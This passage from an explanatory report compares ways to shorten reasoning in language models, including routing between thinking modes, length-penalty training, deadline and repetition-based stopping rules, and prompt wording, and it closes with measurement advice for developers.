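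All the remedies saved tokens on simple questions, but accuracy on hard questions fell in five of the six pairings. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that improving performance on one kind of question often lowers it on the other. L1's loss of 13 points on Qwen3-8B is strong evidence for this. The smallest differences are weaker evidence because 60 competition problems make up half of the hard score, so one problem changes it by 0.8 points.

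A router can also avoid the trade-off by sending each question to either thinking or non-thinking mode. Aggarwal and colleagues compared a trained router with an ideal one that sent every simple question to non-thinking mode and every hard one to thinking mode. The figures are averages over several Qwen3 models.

| Method | Accuracy, simple (%) | Thinking tokens, simple | Accuracy, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
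| always think | 97.0 | 1,544 | 45.9 |
| never think | 94.5 | 0 | 13.7 |
| trained router | 95.9 | 876 | 41.7 |
| ideal router | 94.5 | 0 | 45.9 |

The trained router kept most of the accuracy on hard questions but still used more than half of the original thinking tokens on simple ones. The "ideal" router is ideal only by the benchmark's scoring, which penalises thinking. It got more simple questions wrong than the trained router, so a developer who cares more about errors than tokens might prefer the trained one.

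Adding an instruction not to overthink cut thinking on simple questions by 23 per cent, from 1,493 to 1,147 tokens, and left accuracy at 96.7 per cent. Accuracy on hard questions fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Asking the models to think step by step, a common practice before reasoning models, lengthened the traces by 10 per cent and slightly lowered accuracy on simple questions. The instruction not to overthink is therefore easy to add and fairly safe, but more than a thousand tokens is still far too many for the steel rod question.

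### The same kind of training on S1-Bench

Zhang and colleagues tested five training methods on S1-Bench and AIME 2024. The table shows results for DeepSeek's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, and S1-Bench lengths are in tokens.

| Method | 1.5B tokens | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B AIME (%) | 7B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 489 | 81.5 | 28.1 | 454 | 95.2 | 52.9 |
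| ShorterBetter | 143 | 86.7 | 18.9 | 163 | 97.2 | 53.3 |
| Laser-D | 353 | 85.6 | 34.2 | 351 | 97.3 | 58.3 |
| TLMRE | 185 | 87.2 | 31.6 | 270 | 97.4 | 52.3 |
| AdaptThink | 365 | 84.8 | 31.0 | 317 | 97.0 | 55.6 |
| AutoThink | 111 | 60.1 | 34.6 | 66 | 91.8 | 54.8 |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, four of the five methods shortened responses and raised accuracy on simple questions for both models. These results are more encouraging than their conclusion that the methods either carry over poorly to simple questions or sacrifice accuracy. TLMRE, which penalises length during training, cut the smaller model's responses by 62 per cent and also improved its AIME score. The extra training, rather than the shorter text, may have caused the gains in accuracy.

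Models can lose accuracy when they skip thinking too readily. The smaller version of AutoThink skipped it in 91 per cent of its S1-Bench responses and lost 21 points of accuracy. Many S1-Bench questions were evidently not simple for a model this small.

AdaptThink has the opposite weakness. Its 7-billion-parameter version skipped thinking in 77 per cent of responses on MATH500 but only 26 per cent on S1-Bench, where the questions are much easier. This is probably because it learned to recognise easy mathematics rather than easy questions in general. Consistent with this explanation, AdaptThink saved 82 per cent of thinking tokens overall on OptimalThinkingBench but only 37 per cent on the questions outside mathematics.

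### Setting a deadline

A stopping rule leaves the model as it is and ends the trace from outside. THOUGHTTERMINATOR, which Pu and colleagues proposed in April 2025, uses a deadline:

1. Another model estimates how difficult the question is, and the program converts that estimate into a token limit.
2. The reasoning model starts to write. Every 250 tokens, or halfway to the deadline if that is sooner, the program inserts a message with the number of tokens used and the number left.
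3. At each interruption, the program looks for a final answer in the required format and stops if it finds one.
4. If the deadline passes without an answer, the program tells the model that time is up and forces it to write one.

The method sharply reduced length, but its effect on accuracy depended on the model. Accuracy rose from 50 to 80 per cent for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model and fell from 94 to 80 per cent for QwQ-32B. With the deadlines, all five models tested scored between 79 and 81 per cent. The stronger models seem to have lost most of their advantage, perhaps because they had been using the extra tokens well.

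### Stopping when the reasoning repeats itself

Min and colleagues look for repetition instead. Their method, PUMA, assumes that a model has probably finished its useful work when new steps restate old ones. It works as follows:

1. A small separate model turns each step of the trace into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the step with the one before.
2. If the similarity is above 0.35, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, PUMA marks the step as repetitive and makes the reasoning model give a trial answer.
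3. PUMA calculates the model's confidence in that answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.81, the confidence is 0.90.
4. The model continues to the next repetitive step and gives another trial answer.
5. PUMA stops the trace if the first confidence was above 0.98, the two answers match, and confidence has fallen by no more than 0.03. Otherwise the model continues.

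After 50 steps, a fallback rule ends the trace if there is a run of repetitive steps and any trial answer so far had a confidence above 0.8.

Suppose the model calculates that Mia has 19 pencils left, then writes "Let me check: 24 minus 5 is 19" and "Yes, taking 5 from 24 leaves 19." PUMA would probably mark both sentences as repetition, get 19 with high confidence each time, and stop the reasoning. In the harmful version of the trace, the model instead writes "Did Mia give away 5 pencils from each pack?" Because this idea is new, PUMA would probably not stop the model before it reached the wrong answer.

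Min and colleagues compared PUMA with other methods on five hard benchmarks. These results are for the thinking version of Qwen3-30B:

| Method | When the reasoning ends | Accuracy (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| full reasoning | when the model stops by itself | 81.7 | 0 |
| Concise CoT | the prompt sets a word limit | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Answer Convergence | consecutive trial answers agree | 23.2 | 90.9 |
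| DEER | a trial answer has high confidence | 81.3 | 22.4 |
| PUMA | steps repeat and trial answers pass the checks | 82.5 | 28.2 |

Stopping when trial answers agreed worked very poorly on hard problems, because a model can give the same wrong answer several times before it works out the right one. Setting a word limit in the prompt also greatly reduced accuracy. PUMA cut token use by an average of 26.2 per cent across five models. Its small gain in average accuracy is doubtful, since the two AIME sets, with only 30 problems each, make up two fifths of that average. On the larger OlympiadBench, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 2.7 points with PUMA.

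Prompting a model to skip its reasoning can also move the reasoning elsewhere in the output instead of removing it. When Min and colleagues did this with Nvidia's Nemotron-8B on MATH500, the model wrote more than twice as many tokens as usual, and its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 62.8 per cent.

PUMA helps little on the simplest questions because it needs two repetitive steps before it can stop. Min and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well when outputs are very short. Switching thinking off would save more on questions the model can already answer.

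### How much a perfect rule could save

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues asked how well each kind of rule could do if it always made the best decisions. They identified those decisions in hindsight, using their sixteen answers per cut. Full thinking averaged 72.3 per cent accuracy across their six models and four benchmark groups.

| Strategy | What the rule chooses | Thinking tokens needed to match full thinking (%) | Highest possible accuracy (%) |
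|---|---|---|---|
| routing | no trace or a full trace for each question | 71.4 | 73 |
| fixed budget | a token limit for each question | 35.0 | 76 |
| early exit | a stopping point for each trace | 14.2 | 81 |

The ranking of routing, budgets and early exit is mathematically certain, because a budget of zero or unlimited length reproduces routing, and a rule that can stop each trace separately can reproduce any budget. Only the sizes of the gaps are findings, and they probably overstate early exit's advantage, since it picks from the most measurements and so benefits most from chance.

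Guan and colleagues also tested one published method for each strategy: ThinkSwitcher for routing, Predictive Scheduling for budgets and ThinkBrake for early exit. Each fell short of the ideal result for its strategy. The comparison did not include PUMA, so it doesn't show whether PUMA would come closer.

The token counts don't include the computation used to decide when to stop, and that computation can cancel the savings. In tests by Min and colleagues, DEER was slower than full reasoning on two DeepSeek models because it required so many trial answers. PUMA made the same models 1.40 and 1.28 times as fast.

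Routing looks weak in the table because the benchmarks are hard and the models often failed without thinking. On simple questions, non-thinking mode is usually right, so a good router could save nearly all the thinking tokens. Early exit is more useful when some thinking is necessary but the amount is hard to predict.

### Shorter traces with as many harmful turns

Stopping early removes repetition more easily than it removes errors. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that ends the reasoning trace once the trial answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps, and averaged the results over their models for images and text.

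| Rule | Accuracy (%) | Average steps | Harmful rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no early stopping | 66.5 | 17.2 | 10.1 |
| same answer for 5 steps | 64.3 | 8.9 | 18.4 |
| same answer for 2 steps | 63.2 | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Early-stopping rules reportedly cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking. The proposed explanation is that stopping early can also prevent a model from correcting a mistake. For example, if the correct answer is 19 and the model's trial answers run 19, 4, 4, 4, 19, the rule stops at 4, although the full trace would have returned to 19.

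The reported rise in the harmful rate is hard to accept. Accuracy plus the harmful rate gives the share of traces that were right at some point, which is 76.6 per cent without early stopping. Shortening the same traces can't increase that share, yet it is 82.7 per cent under the five-step rule. The researchers may have generated new traces or calculated the rates differently. The fall in accuracy is easier to interpret and means that stopping early lost more right answers than it saved.

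Training may work better than a stopping rule. DualMind-VLM, a model trained to choose whether to reason, wrote about half as many steps as VL-Rethinker, a model trained to think more. Its accuracy was almost the same, and its harmful rate was 8.6 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for VL-Rethinker. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

### One request with three wordings

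Prompt wording matters most for the visible answer. For example, the question "What was the first standard metre bar, made in London, made of?" contains an error, because the bar was platinum but was made in France. The replies below are invented to show what each wording encourages, not how often a model would reply that way.

| Added instruction | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| none | "The first standard metre bar was made of platinum, which resists corrosion. Craftsmen in London finished it in 1799, and the Royal Society guarded it for a century." |
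| "Answer in one word." | "Platinum." |
| "Answer first, add only what is needed, and correct any false assumption." | "Platinum. The bar was made in France, not London." |

With no limit, the model can correct the user's mistake but can also build on it, and this reply adds two false statements. The one-word limit prevents these additions but leaves the user believing that the bar came from London. The limit would do more harm if the question were "Who made the first standard metre bar in London?", because a single name would be a false answer.

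The last wording is a proposal based on the evidence, and nobody seems to have tested it. "Add only what is needed" should reduce unnecessary statements while still allowing necessary ones. The wording also asks the model to correct false assumptions, because instructions to be brief made several models in Phare more likely to accept them. But this request could lead a model to "correct" a true assumption, much as warnings about missing information made some models worse on ordinary questions.

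"Answer first" suits questions that the model can answer reliably. On a harder question, a model with no reasoning trace may give a wrong answer and then justify it. With a reasoning model, the instruction should affect only the order of what the user reads. None of the three wordings reliably shortens the trace, which is what the effort setting is for.

### What to measure before adopting a change

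Anthropic advises developers to run a representative sample of their own requests with and without any new instruction, and to compare how often the model thinks, how many tokens it writes, how long it takes and how good the answers are. The experiments above suggest some additions:

- Test simple and hard requests separately, because a saving on one can hide a loss on the other. Include some requests with missing facts or false assumptions.
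- Count thinking tokens and visible tokens separately, to see whether reasoning has moved from the trace into the answer.
- Record wrong answers, refusals and unfinished replies separately.
- Check the added statements in a sample of correct answers.
- Run the old setting twice to see how many answers change by chance.

Comparing effort levels on simple questions requires large samples because errors are rare. Suppose a lower effort level raises the error rate from 2 to 3 per cent, which is a 50 per cent increase in errors. A developer would need about 3,800 questions per setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change at the usual significance level, if the two settings get different questions. Using the same questions for both usually reduces the number. A test on 100 questions would probably miss the change.

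Cost needs to be measured over whole conversations as well as single replies. Anthropic's system can store the earlier part of a conversation to avoid processing it again at full price, but changing the effort level partway through can make the stored copy unusable. In Anthropic's example, the system had to store 3,546 tokens again after a switch from medium to low. For a short factual question late in a long conversation, storing the text again could cost more than the shorter trace saves. Anthropic is testing a way to change the effort for a single message without losing the stored copy.
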